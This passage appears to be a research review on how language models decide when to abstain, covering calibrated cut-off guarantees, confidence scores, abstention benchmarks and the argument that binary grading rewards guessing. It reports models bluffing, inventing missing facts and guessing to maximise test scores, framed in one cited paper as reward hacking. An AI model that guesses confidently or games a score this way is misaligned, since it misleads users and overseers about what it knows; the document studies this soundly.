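The developer can avoid the correction by testing the cut-offs in a fixed order, from strictest to most permissive, and stopping at the first failure. A bad cut-off can then be certified only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The order has to start at a cut-off that accepts enough cases, because at a 5% target any cut-off that accepts fewer than 59 fails even with no errors. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a method for decision systems built on language models, uses one half of the calibration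 data to propose cut-offs and the other half to test them in this way.

### How much can a language model still answer?

Two recent methods apply these bounds to question answering. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) guarantees with 95% confidence that the true error rate among the answered questions is no higher than the target. It avoids the correction by requiring every stricter cut-off to pass as well. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the model Qwen2.5-14B kept 85% of its correct answers at a target error rate of 15%, compared with 49% under an earlier method, conformal alignment. These percentages are shares of the correct answers, not coverage. Wang and colleagues scored a trial as zero if the error rate on the test questions exceeded the target, so the model probably kept more than 85% in a typical trial.

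*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) offers the same kind of high-probability guarantee with a method called CIC, and it does report coverage. The confidence score measures how closely ten sampled answers agree in meaning. Dong and Shinnou split the questions at random into calibration and test halves 100 times. The table gives average coverage on CommonsenseQA with the Clopper–Pearson bound.

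| Model | Error rate when answering everything | Coverage at 5% target | at 10% | at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17% | 66% | 87% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24% | 18% | 62% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27% | 39% | 61% | 77% |
| Vicuna-13B | 35% | 4% | 13% | 47% |

A model that is wrong 17% of the time has to lower its error rate only slightly to meet a 15% target. At a 5% target, coverage depends heavily on how well the model ranks its answers. Qwen2.5-3B makes fewer errors overall than Llama-3.1-8B but keeps less than half the coverage, presumably because more of its errors are near the top of its ranking.

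The theorem behind CIC doesn't quite cover these experiments, because it requires the correction for multiple attempts, which Dong and Shinnou left out. They say they tested the cut-offs in a fixed order instead, but their printed algorithm carries on after a failure and keeps the most permissive cut-off that passes. Average error was still below the target except for two Vicuna models at the 5% target, where one averaged 5.5% on CommonsenseQA and the other 5.7% on a trivia test. The method found a cut-off in only 14 of the 100 splits in the first case and in one split in the second. A weak model passes only when the calibration half happens to contain few errors, and the other half then contains more than its share. The guarantee allows for some of this, because it counts every split without a cut-off as a success. A developer who gets a cut-off for a weak model should therefore be less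 than 95% confident that it meets the target.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as an error. On the TriviaQA trivia test, Dong and Shinnou accepted an answer if its similarity to the reference answer reached 0.6, while Wang and colleagues required 0.7. Qwen2.5-14B had an error rate of 8.8% over all questions in the first study, but 19% among the answered questions in the second, at a target of 23%. The two set-ups may differ in other ways, but an error rate certified at 5% under one marking rule could be much higher under another.

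### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction's guarantee relies on the calibration cases and the new case being exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. With 99 calibration cases, the new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 5% chance of being among the five most extreme. This holds for any model, however poor. The classic application gives a list of possible answers that includes the right one in, say, 95% of cases.

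Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, extends the reasoning from lists to average losses. Conformal abstention uses such a rule to decide when a model should decline, and Yadkori and colleagues applied it to hallucinations in 2024. For right-or-wrong answers, a cut-off qualifies if

(wrong answers among the accepted calibration cases + 1) / (all calibration cases + 1) ≤ target

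The extra 1 in the numerator allows for a possible error on the new case. If the 300 accepted cases above came from a calibration set of 500, the left side is 7/501, so the cut-off qualifies for any target of 1.4% or more. But this target limits errors as a share of all cases, including those the system declines. A system that answers 100 cases out of 1,000 and gets 20 wrong has an error rate of 2% on this measure, although one in five of its answers is wrong.

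*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) provides a guarantee for each of the two measures, using a method called SCoRE. The method also handles losses that aren't simply right or wrong, such as the size of an error in predicting how long a patient will stay in intensive care. For each new case, SCoRE computes an e-value, a number constructed so that its product with the unknown loss is at most 1 on average, so a large e-value is evidence that the loss is small. To control the average loss per answered case, SCoRE selects from a whole batch at once. With 100 new cases and a target of 0.1, it can answer 20 cases if each has an e-value of at least 100 / (0.1 × 20) = 50, or 50 cases if each has an e-value of at least 20. It answers the largest group that meets the requirement for its size.

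Both of SCoRE's guarantees hold on average over repeated draws of calibration data and new cases. An average of 5% could mean 2% after half of the calibrations and 8% after the other half. COIN's guarantee limits how often a calibration results in an error rate above the target, but not how far above it. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions against ranking such guarantees by strength, since they control different quantities.

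The average guarantee usually lets the system answer more cases than a high-probability guarantee does. In Bai and Jin's simulations, cut-offs from Hoeffding-type high-probability bounds were much too cautious and released far fewer cases than SCoRE. They also tested SCoRE on AI-written chest X-ray reports, using a weighted loss for false and missed findings, judged against an expert's report. With only 100 calibration cases, the average loss stayed close to the target. Because this loss is not an error rate, the number of reports released can't be compared with the coverage figures in the table.

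### Almost no answers, and unequal ones

A system that declines nearly everything can satisfy all of these guarantees. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, call such a system "vacuously safe" and add a second condition, that it must answer at least a stated share of new cases. Their procedure returns a cut-off only if it can certify that the cut-off meets both conditions. Certification takes more labelled cases as the required share approaches the largest share the system could answer at that error rate. Halving the gap between the two shares takes roughly four times as many cases.

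The guarantees are also averages over people. Suppose the system answers 800 easy calibration questions with 2% errors and 200 hard ones with 20%. The overall error rate is 5.6%, within a target of 10%, but anyone who asks a hard question faces an error rate twice the target. If hard questions become as common as easy ones among those answered, the overall rate rises to 11% even though the model hasn't changed.

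Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found that a single certified cut-off exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups shifted. They then set separate cut-offs by subject and difficulty. On a set of school science questions, the two stronger models had no violations in 500 trials, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder test, the same models either abstained on every question or still exceeded the limit for some group. Part of the difficulty is that dividing the data leaves fewer cases in each group. Certifying an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence requires at least 29 accepted cases without an error for one group. Five groups that share the 5% chance of a wrong certification need at least 44 each.

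### When new cases differ from the calibration set

A certified cut-off can fail badly when the data change. *When Should a Low-Light Pipeline Generate?* (2026) tests a certified rule for choosing which dark photographs to enhance with generative AI. The rate of harmful results was 6.2% on unaltered images. Without recalibration, it rose to between 10.8% and 56.9% on blurred images, depending on the severity of the blur, and to between 15.4% and 32.3% on images with moderate or strong darkening.

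Adding a detector for unusual inputs removed most of the harm. It caught every blurred image, and the harm there fell to zero. But it caught only 32% of the images with the mildest darkening, and 20% of the results were still harmful. The detector relies on the scores, so it can't detect a change that doesn't affect them. These darkened images scored much like ordinary ones, although enhancement was more likely to spoil them.

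When SHIFT-JEV detects a change in the data, it uses the stricter of two cut-offs, one certified on ordinary data and the other on examples of changed data, so a detected change can only make the system more cautious. According to the paper, no guarantee is possible for kinds of change the developer has not seen.

Reweighting is a less drastic repair. In the example with easy and hard questions, the developer can count each hard calibration case four times to match the new mix. That gives 16 + 160 errors in 800 + 800 answers, or 11%, which shows the developer that the cut-off needs to be stricter. This works if the mix of questions has changed but the chance of error on each kind has not. Bai and Jin prove that their guarantees still hold exactly after such a change if the weights are known. If the developer has to estimate the weights, the guarantees hold only in the limit of large samples.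 *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates them from the meaning of the prompts, which requires no new labels but needs enough prompts from the new domain. Reweighting can't help when the right answer to the same question has changed, as can happen after an election.

In Liu and colleagues' simulations of 1,024 settings with changed data, their procedure certified a cut-off in 583 settings when given the exact weights, but in only 8 when it had to estimate them. Neither version had any violations. The version that estimates the weights certified no cut-off when they moved a question-answering system from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, to questions about news stories. Their later analysis suggested that the system could not have reached the required coverage at the permitted error rate. They also prove that if a developer knows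 only a limit on how much more common any type of case has become, no amount of data is enough for a certificate that works for every such change.

When the inputs change, the most dependable way to restore the guarantee is to recalibrate on newly labelled data. Salem and colleagues restored theirs this way after a change in the prompts. But someone first has to notice the change and then check enough new answers by hand, including at least a few dozen that the system would have given with confidence.

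## How can a language model tell that it does not know?

Every cut-off needs a confidence score, which is harder to get from a language model than from an image classifier. A classifier gives a probability to each class on a fixed list. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token, but none of these is the probability that the finished answer is true.

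### Token probabilities

The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that token probabilities mix variation in wording with doubt about the meaning. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of saying 1973 when asked when the Sydney Opera House opened. It might write "1973", "It opened in 1973" or "The building opened to the public in 1973", each with a probability of 0.3. A developer who required the written text to have a probability of at least 0.75 would withhold all three.

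The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so it tends to fall as the text gets longer. A sentence of 20 tokens at 0.95 each has a probability of only 0.36. Averaging per token corrects for this but can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If the token for a year has a probability of 0.4 and the other 19 tokens have 0.99 each, the geometric mean is still about 0.95. The lowest token probability, 0.4, is the better warning of a possible error.

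Yang and colleagues compared several scores for predicting which mathematics problems Qwen3-4B could solve. They measured success by macro F1, which gives equal weight to the solvable and the unsolvable problems and is 1 for a perfect prediction. The lowest token probability in a single answer reached 0.76, close to the 0.78 reached by agreement between five answers. Scores computed from the question alone, without any training, reached at most 0.57. Token probabilities require no extra computation once the model has answered, but some providers don't reveal them.

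### Agreement between repeated answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the most common answer appears. With free text, the developer must first work out which answers mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2023, as part of a score called semantic entropy. A second model compares the answers, and two are grouped only if each implies the other. "1973" and "It opened in 1973" are therefore grouped. "October 1973" implies "1973" but not the reverse, so the rule separates them even though both are correct.

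Semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. Suppose six of ten answers mean 1973, three mean 1974 and one means 1965. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.90

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers gave the same year and 2.30 if they gave ten different years. Without grouping answers by meaning, ten different wordings of "1973" would also score 2.30. The original method weights each answer by its probability. The version used here only counts answers, so it also works when token probabilities are unavailable, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes.

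Unlike plain agreement, semantic entropy takes the minority answers into account. If the four minority answers above were all 1974, the entropy would be 0.67, and if they were four different years, it would be 1.23. Agreement would be 60% in both cases. But Chow's rule depends only on the chance that the best answer is right, and the extra information doesn't seem to help much. In Yang's comparison, semantic entropy scored 0.75, slightly below plain agreement.

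*Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found that the two methods worked about equally well when Llama-3.3-70B answered questions about tables. Both had an AUROC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer gets the higher confidence score. Each method needed five answers per question, so it took roughly five times the computing of a single answer. Presenting the same table in four formats and checking whether the four answers agreed worked about as well.

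Agreement measures consistency, so it fails when a model has learned something false and repeats it every time. Ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of 0. The opposite problem occurs on questions with several correct answers, because a model that knows them all may name a different one each time. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) studies such questions.

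A very weak model gives few correct answers to select. In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.77 for the small Llama-3.2-1B on one benchmark but only 0.54 on another. On the second, selective risk averaged about 96% over the risk-coverage curve, so hardly any of the model's answers were right.

### Stated confidence

The method that needs the least computation is to ask the model how confident it is. A variant called P(True) is to show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and use the probability of the token "True" as the confidence score.

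In the study of table questions, neither method did much better than chance for Llama-3.3-70B, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.57. The model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average, compared with about 10 points for agreement between answers. But in *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), which tested language models that take audio as input, P(True) generally did better than scores based on token probabilities, although semantic entropy was more consistent. Because results vary by task, a developer who wants to use stated confidence has to test it on the task at hand.

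### Probes and outside checks

A probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text, to predict whether an answer is right. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* also describes probes that estimate semantic entropy from a single run, so the model does not have to generate repeated answers.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. On long answers, simple linear probes had AUROCs above 0.85, and probes that also adjusted a small number of the model's weights exceeded 0.89. Token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, reached only 0.71 to 0.74. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the best probes still missed about a third of the invented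 details. On short trivia questions, token entropy reached up to 0.94, so the probes had less room to improve on it.

A probe adds almost no computation, but training one requires labelled answers and access to the model's activations. For three further models, 2,000 annotated answers per model were enough to train a probe. Probes can also work before the model writes anything. In Yang's mathematics test, a probe that used only the question reached a macro F1 of about 0.71, well above the scores of untrained methods that also used only the question.

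When documents are available, a developer can check the answer against them instead of relying on the model's own signals. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) splits each scientific claim into conditions that must hold and uses a separate model to look for sentences that support or contradict each one. Withholding low-confidence verdicts substantially reduced errors at moderate coverage for all six language models tested. However, the confidence score comes from whichever essential condition has the clearest evidence. If a biomedical question depends on two such conditions, and the abstract strongly supports one but doesn't mention the other, the system answers "yes" with high confidence.

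### Familiar names and obscure facts

Research on the inner workings of language models suggests that they sometimes guess because a mechanism that normally stops them from answering has been suppressed. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such a mechanism in Claude, a circuit that produces "can't answer" by default. When the model recognises a name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan's, another group of internal features suppresses this default and the model answers. For an unfamiliar name, "Michael Batkin", the default stays on and the model says it doesn't know. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

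The underlying paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model by today's standards. If the same mechanism operates in other models, they are most likely to answer wrongly about names that appear in their training data with little information attached, because the name is familiar enough to switch off the default of declining to answer even when the model hasn't learned the fact the user wants.

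*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found that models tended to decline questions about invented artworks and papers but guess about real, obscure ones. The test had 350 short questions and used the same wording for both kinds. The obscure items included works shown in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items leave some traces in the training data, so a guess might be right, whereas invented items leave none.

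The result means that a test that uses only invented names will overstate how well a model recognises the limits of its knowledge. Researchers can easily produce such names, but people mostly ask about things that exist.

Abstention was also much less common when the models wrote long answers. The main part of the benchmark consists of three-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming, and the models had to cite sources for their claims in all but programming. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60%, or 30% with web search. Search mostly helped the models find real sources. On research questions, search reduced the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28% to 6%, but the cited source still did not support 52% of the claims. A model that finds the right paper has more reason to answer, but it may not have read the passage that the claim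 depends on.

### Questions that have no answer as asked

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on over 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. The questions involve missing facts, unclear requests, false premises, matters of opinion, facts that nobody knows, and answers that have changed since the model's training. In one example of a missing fact, a vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and nobody can work out the dose without the dog's weight. The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model declined to answer or pointed out the problem. Another language model marked the responses and agreed with human judgements 88% of the time.

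The models did well on questions whose answers nobody knows, but some almost never abstained on a set of medical cases with missing details. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference. In two comparisons, Kirichenko and colleagues tested a model before and after training to reason at length, and recall fell by 24% on average. Recall fell even on mathematics, which this training emphasises. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and then solved the completed problem.

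Letting the model s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The written reasoning often included doubts, yet the final answer was definite. Instructions describing when to decline increased abstention recall with little loss of precision. Kirichenko and colleagues don't think such instructions fix the underlying fault, but the improvement suggests that the models can recognise more of the questions they should decline than they decline by default.

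The finding about reasoning doesn't apply to every model. Kirichenko and colleagues themselves got mixed results when they varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1. On Fan's short questions, GPT-5.2 abstained much more often with reasoning switched on, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less. So the effect seems to depend on how a developer trains the model to reason.

*TIAR* (2026) reports results for newer models on six of the datasets. On mathematics problems made unanswerable, recall was 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 68% for GPT-5.2. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 53 unanswerable problems, in which case the gap would be only three problems. The gap was much larger on questions whose answers had changed since training, where recall was 73% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 36% for GPT-5.2.

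A model that lacks recent information may also deny that something happened. *DeclineCraft* (2026) asked models about material published after a cut-off date. Without access to documents, the models rejected the premise of the question in 32% of responses. Such a denial can mislead the user more than "I don't know", because it is a claim that may well be false.

The most recent comparison, *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), distinguishes how often a model abstains from whether it abstains on the right questions. It gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the correct option with a wrong one. With the correct option present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained on 36% to 49% of questions, and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. Removing the correct option raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically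 significant for only two models, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each. The differences between models therefore mostly reflect how readily each one abstains, whether or not the correct option is present.

### The commit-abstain circuit

Models sometimes answer a question even though their activations contain evidence that it is unanswerable. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports this for reasoning models given unsolvable problems. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts responsible for this behaviour in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions with no definite answer and reading tasks where the text lacked the answer.

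Their measure compares two logits just before the model writes its first token: that of the most likely token to begin an ordinary answer, and that of the most likely token to begin a phrase such as "I don't know". If the logits are 14 and 11, the margin is +3 and the model is expected to answer. The sign of the margin correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases. The margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but in every test it was positive for some unanswerable questions.

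Semantic entropy averaged only about 0.53 on the same task. One likely reason is that a model that repeatedly answers that the text lacks the information is as consistent as one that repeatedly gives a well-known fact. An entropy of 0 can therefore mean either that the model knows the answer or that it recognises the text doesn't contain one.

To find the circuit, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each of the model's attention heads and feed-forward layers, the components that process the text. They tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they pushed all the gates towards closed and labelled the components whose gates stayed open "commitment-promoting". Separately, they pushed all the gates towards open and labelled the components whose gates stayed closed "abstention-promoting". In a typical model, the two groups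 made up about 5% of all components.

Strengthening the abstention-promoting components up to threefold reduced the rate of false answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%. However, the models also declined 41.5% of answerable questions, up from 32.0%. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the overall error rate would hardly have changed, from 30.8% to 30.6%, so the intervention had much the same effect as moving the cut-off for answering.

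A small classifier trained on the circuit's activations was better at telling the two kinds of question apart. It raised the share of correct decisions by 12.2 percentage points and cut false abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. On two datasets not used in its training, the average gain was 6.9 points. So the activations contain useful information that the model's first token doesn't reflect.

Nguyen and colleagues think the model gives false answers because its early layers build up a preference for answering, and the components that favour abstention act later and are often too weak to reverse it. The margins fit this account, since they rose through the first 80% of the layers even when the model eventually abstained.

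The label "commitment-promoting" is imprecise. A gate stays open if its component makes the margin higher on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. A component that pushed towards abstention only on unanswerable questions would also do this, and so would be labelled commitment-promoting. This may explain why removing the commitment-promoting components changed far more decisions from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than from answering to abstaining (3.4%), a result that Nguyen and colleagues call counterintuitive.

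The study also covers only unanswerable questions. A question about a real but obscure date is different, because it has an answer that the model may get wrong.

### Abstaining partway through the reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it reaches a wrong answer. Deciding whether to abstain after reading only the question would avoid that work, but the question often contains little sign of where the reasoning will fail. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lets the model start reasoning and abstain at any point.

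The rule applies Chow's reasoning to each token, with a fixed reward for abstaining, say 0.3 points. After every token, a probe estimates the chance that the final answer will be right, and the model stops and abstains as soon as this chance falls below 0.3. The developer collects many solutions, checks their final answers, and trains the probe to predict from the activations at each token whether the final answer will be right. The probe is tiny compared with the language model, so checking every token takes very little compute.

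Davidov and colleagues tested the rule on competition mathematics problems, setting the reward so that the models abstained on 90% of them. Phi-3's accuracy rose from 16% when it answered every problem to 64% on those it answered under the rule, compared with 34% for the best competing method. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best competing method.

Out of 1,000 problems, Qwen2.5 would normally solve about 430, but under the rule it answers only 100, 91 of them correctly. That could make sense if a stronger model takes over the other 900, but much less so if they go unanswered.

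The rule saved somewhat less computing than deciding from the question alone, because the model has to write part of a solution before it stops. It saved 63% to 86% as much at a 10% abstention rate, and 92% to 95% as much at a 90% rate.

Stopping early can also cut off reasoning that would have recovered. Suppose the estimated chance of success drops to 0.2 after 100 tokens because of a slip, but would rise to 0.9 by token 300 after the model corrected it. The rule abstains at token 100, while a single check at token 300 would have let the model finish. Davidov and colleagues prove that their rule is at least as good as a single later check if such recoveries never happen and the estimates are exact. Neither condition holds perfectly in practice, but in their experiments the rule did better than every alternative they tested, at all abstention rates.

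## Do tests that ignore wrong answers reward guessing?

Most tests of language models count only right answers, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. Under this binary grading, a developer who teaches a model to abstain when it is unsure can expect a lower score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why hallucinations persist although researchers know many ways to reduce them. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version with a new experiment in April 2026.

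### Why a guess never loses

Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday. Any date it picks has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a guess earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns nothing. If the model guesses on 365 such questions, it gains about one point and gives about 364 false birthdays, which don't affect its score.

The general proof assumes that every abstention scores 0 and that at least one possible answer scores 1. Whatever the model believes, some answer then has a chance of being right, so giving that answer has an expected score above 0 and abstaining is never the best choice. Chow's rule gives the same result when the error penalty L is 0. Web search doesn't change this, because a wrong guess still carries no penalty when the search finds nothing useful.

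Suppose two models both know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. If one declines the remaining 30 and the second guesses and gets 3 of them right, the guesser ranks higher, by 73 to 70, despite giving 27 false answers. Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods, so Kalai and colleagues expect the scores to favour guessing throughout a model's development. The proof establishes only what would maximise the score, so how strongly test scores shape real models is still an empirical question.

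The preprint's table covers ten influential tests, most of them from two general leaderboards. Nine use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". They include multiple-choice science exams, competition mathematics and SWE-bench, where a model has to fix faults in real software. On SWE-bench, a patch that doesn't work scores the same as a message that the model couldn't find the fault.

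The tenth test, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6 points, and one that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4. Even on this test, "I don't know" might score lower than a partly invented answer. Language models also sometimes accept long wrong answers when grading, which slightly increases the reward for bluffing.

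### How pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues separately explain how hallucinations arise. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. They prove that pretraining produces false statements even if everything in the text is true.

The proof compares writing with the simpler task of telling valid statements from false ones, on a half-and-half mixture of the two. Any language model can do this task if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. The main theorem is

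error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in telling valid from false − V/E − δ

V and E are the numbers of possible valid and false statements. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it counts as valid and their actual share of the text. Pretraining tends to make this gap small. For birthdays, V/E is small too, because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. Nobody can tell a correct birthday they haven't seen from a wrong one, so the model must make errors when it writes about unseen birthdays.

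For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reason is that the share of facts seen once is an estimate of how often the model will face a fact it has never seen, not that one mention is too few to learn from. Similarly, a naturalist who keeps finding species only once can infer that many others are still undiscovered.

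The full bound subtracts further terms from that share:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears once, N is the number of training examples, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With s = 20% and δ = 0, the bound is 7.7% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. The 20% figure therefore approximates the bound for very large training sets.

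Invented references fit this account less well, because most publications are mentioned many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is worse than a database at storing titles. The theorem also doesn't make hallucination inevitable after further training. A program that looked up a fixed list of facts and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors start in pretraining and that binary grading keeps later training from removing them.

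### The SimpleQA experiment

In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues test whether the scoring rule affects which system looks better. They use SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as in which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. It describes the ideal model as one that skips questions when it isn't confident of the answer. But developers often report only accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly.

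In the experiment, Kalai and colleagues applied a consistency check to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers a question twice, then reads both answers and judges whether they agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. Many better methods exist, but they chose this one for its simplicity.

The models first answered under a closed rubric, where the prompt did not mention scoring. They then answered under open rubrics, where the prompt stated that abstaining would earn 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 of a point. These rewards correspond to error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. (The preprint misprints the third penalty as 2.) At a penalty of 0 (L = 0), the instructions tell the model never to abstain, so the check picked the better of the two answers instead.

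The table gives the average points per question on the error-penalty scale.

| Model | Closed rubric, L = 0 | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| with check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| with check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
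| with check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| with check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which counts only right answers. The check lowered it for all four models, so a developer who looked only at that column would reject the check. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, that share fell from 28% to 9%. Per hundred questions, the check removed 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones for Gemini 3 Pro, 30 and 7 for GPT-5, 32 and 13 for Grok 4, and 10 and 3 for Claude Opus 4.5.

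Under open rubrics, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. Without it, all four models scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9.

Rescoring the closed-rubric answers at a higher penalty gives a rough idea of how large such losses can be. At L = 3, Gemini 3 Pro gets 0.71 − 3 × 0.28 = −0.13 without the check and 0.61 − 3 × 0.09 = +0.34 with it. The check raises GPT-5 from about −0.83 to 0, Grok 4 from −0.92 to −0.09, and Claude Opus 4.5 from −0.53 to −0.26. At L = 9, all four score below zero even with the check, from roughly −0.2 for Gemini 3 Pro to −1.5 for Claude Opus 4.5. The models gave these answers without knowing the penalty, so their open-rubric scores will differ.

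The experiment is good evidence that scoring by accuracy discourages developers from adopting a method that removes far more wrong answers than right ones. It is weaker evidence that the prompt has to state the penalty. In the closed-rubric column for L = 1, the check already scores higher for all four models, so penalising errors is enough to change the ranking. The open rubric matters more at L = 0, where the check no longer lowers accuracy. But that result compares one answer with the better of two, so the gain of one or two percentage points comes from the second attempt, not from abstaining.

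The better argument for open rubrics is that they let one model do well at every penalty. If the prompt doesn't state the penalty, a developer has to choose one level of caution, which will be too high for some tests and too low for others.

A comparison of two smaller OpenAI models shows how tests that ignore wrong answers can reward guessing. Under the closed rubric, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the SimpleQA questions right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, so it had higher accuracy despite making nearly four times as many errors. When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of questions and had the higher accuracy, at 21.8% to o4-mini's 20.2%.

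The same figures also suggest that GPT-5-mini was mostly right to abstain. When told to guess, it answered another 61.7% of the questions and got only about one in eleven of them right, which added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 of wrong ones. But even when it was free to abstain, more than half of its answers were wrong (20.8% of all questions, out of the 36.8% it answered).

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports a similar comparison, in which GPT-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% of questions and o4-mini on 75%. InfoQ (2025) described this as a sign that OpenAI's effort to reduce hallucinations had succeeded. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions and got 22% right, so when it did answer, it was still more likely to be wrong than right.

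### Does the grading cause the guessing?

The experiment changed the scoring rule and the prompt but did not retrain any model, so it can't show that binary grading made the models guess in the first place. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate them empirically. It proposes separating them by comparing questions about obscure but real works with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve the fact in both cases, but the honest answer differs.

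Fan and colleagues found that models declined questions about invented works but guessed about obscure real ones. An incentive to guess would explain this difference, because a guess can be right only if the work exists. The mechanism that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude, where a familiar name suppresses the model's default of declining to answer, would also explain it.

The negative scores at L = 3 and L = 9 are also hard to explain by the test's incentives. The prompt stated how much credit abstaining would earn, yet the models guessed often enough to lower their own scores. Either they overestimated their chances of being right or they failed to apply the rule. In an example from the preprint, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, although the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it. Training aimed at binary tests might have produced this behaviour,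 but so could pretraining or a model's poor sense of what it knows.

GPT-5-mini counts against the stronger versions of the argument. It declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions while the leading tests still rewarded guessing, so the tests evidently did not prevent its developer from making a cautious model, although they made the result look like a step backwards. Developers also choose which scores to publish. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, included several tests with binary grading.

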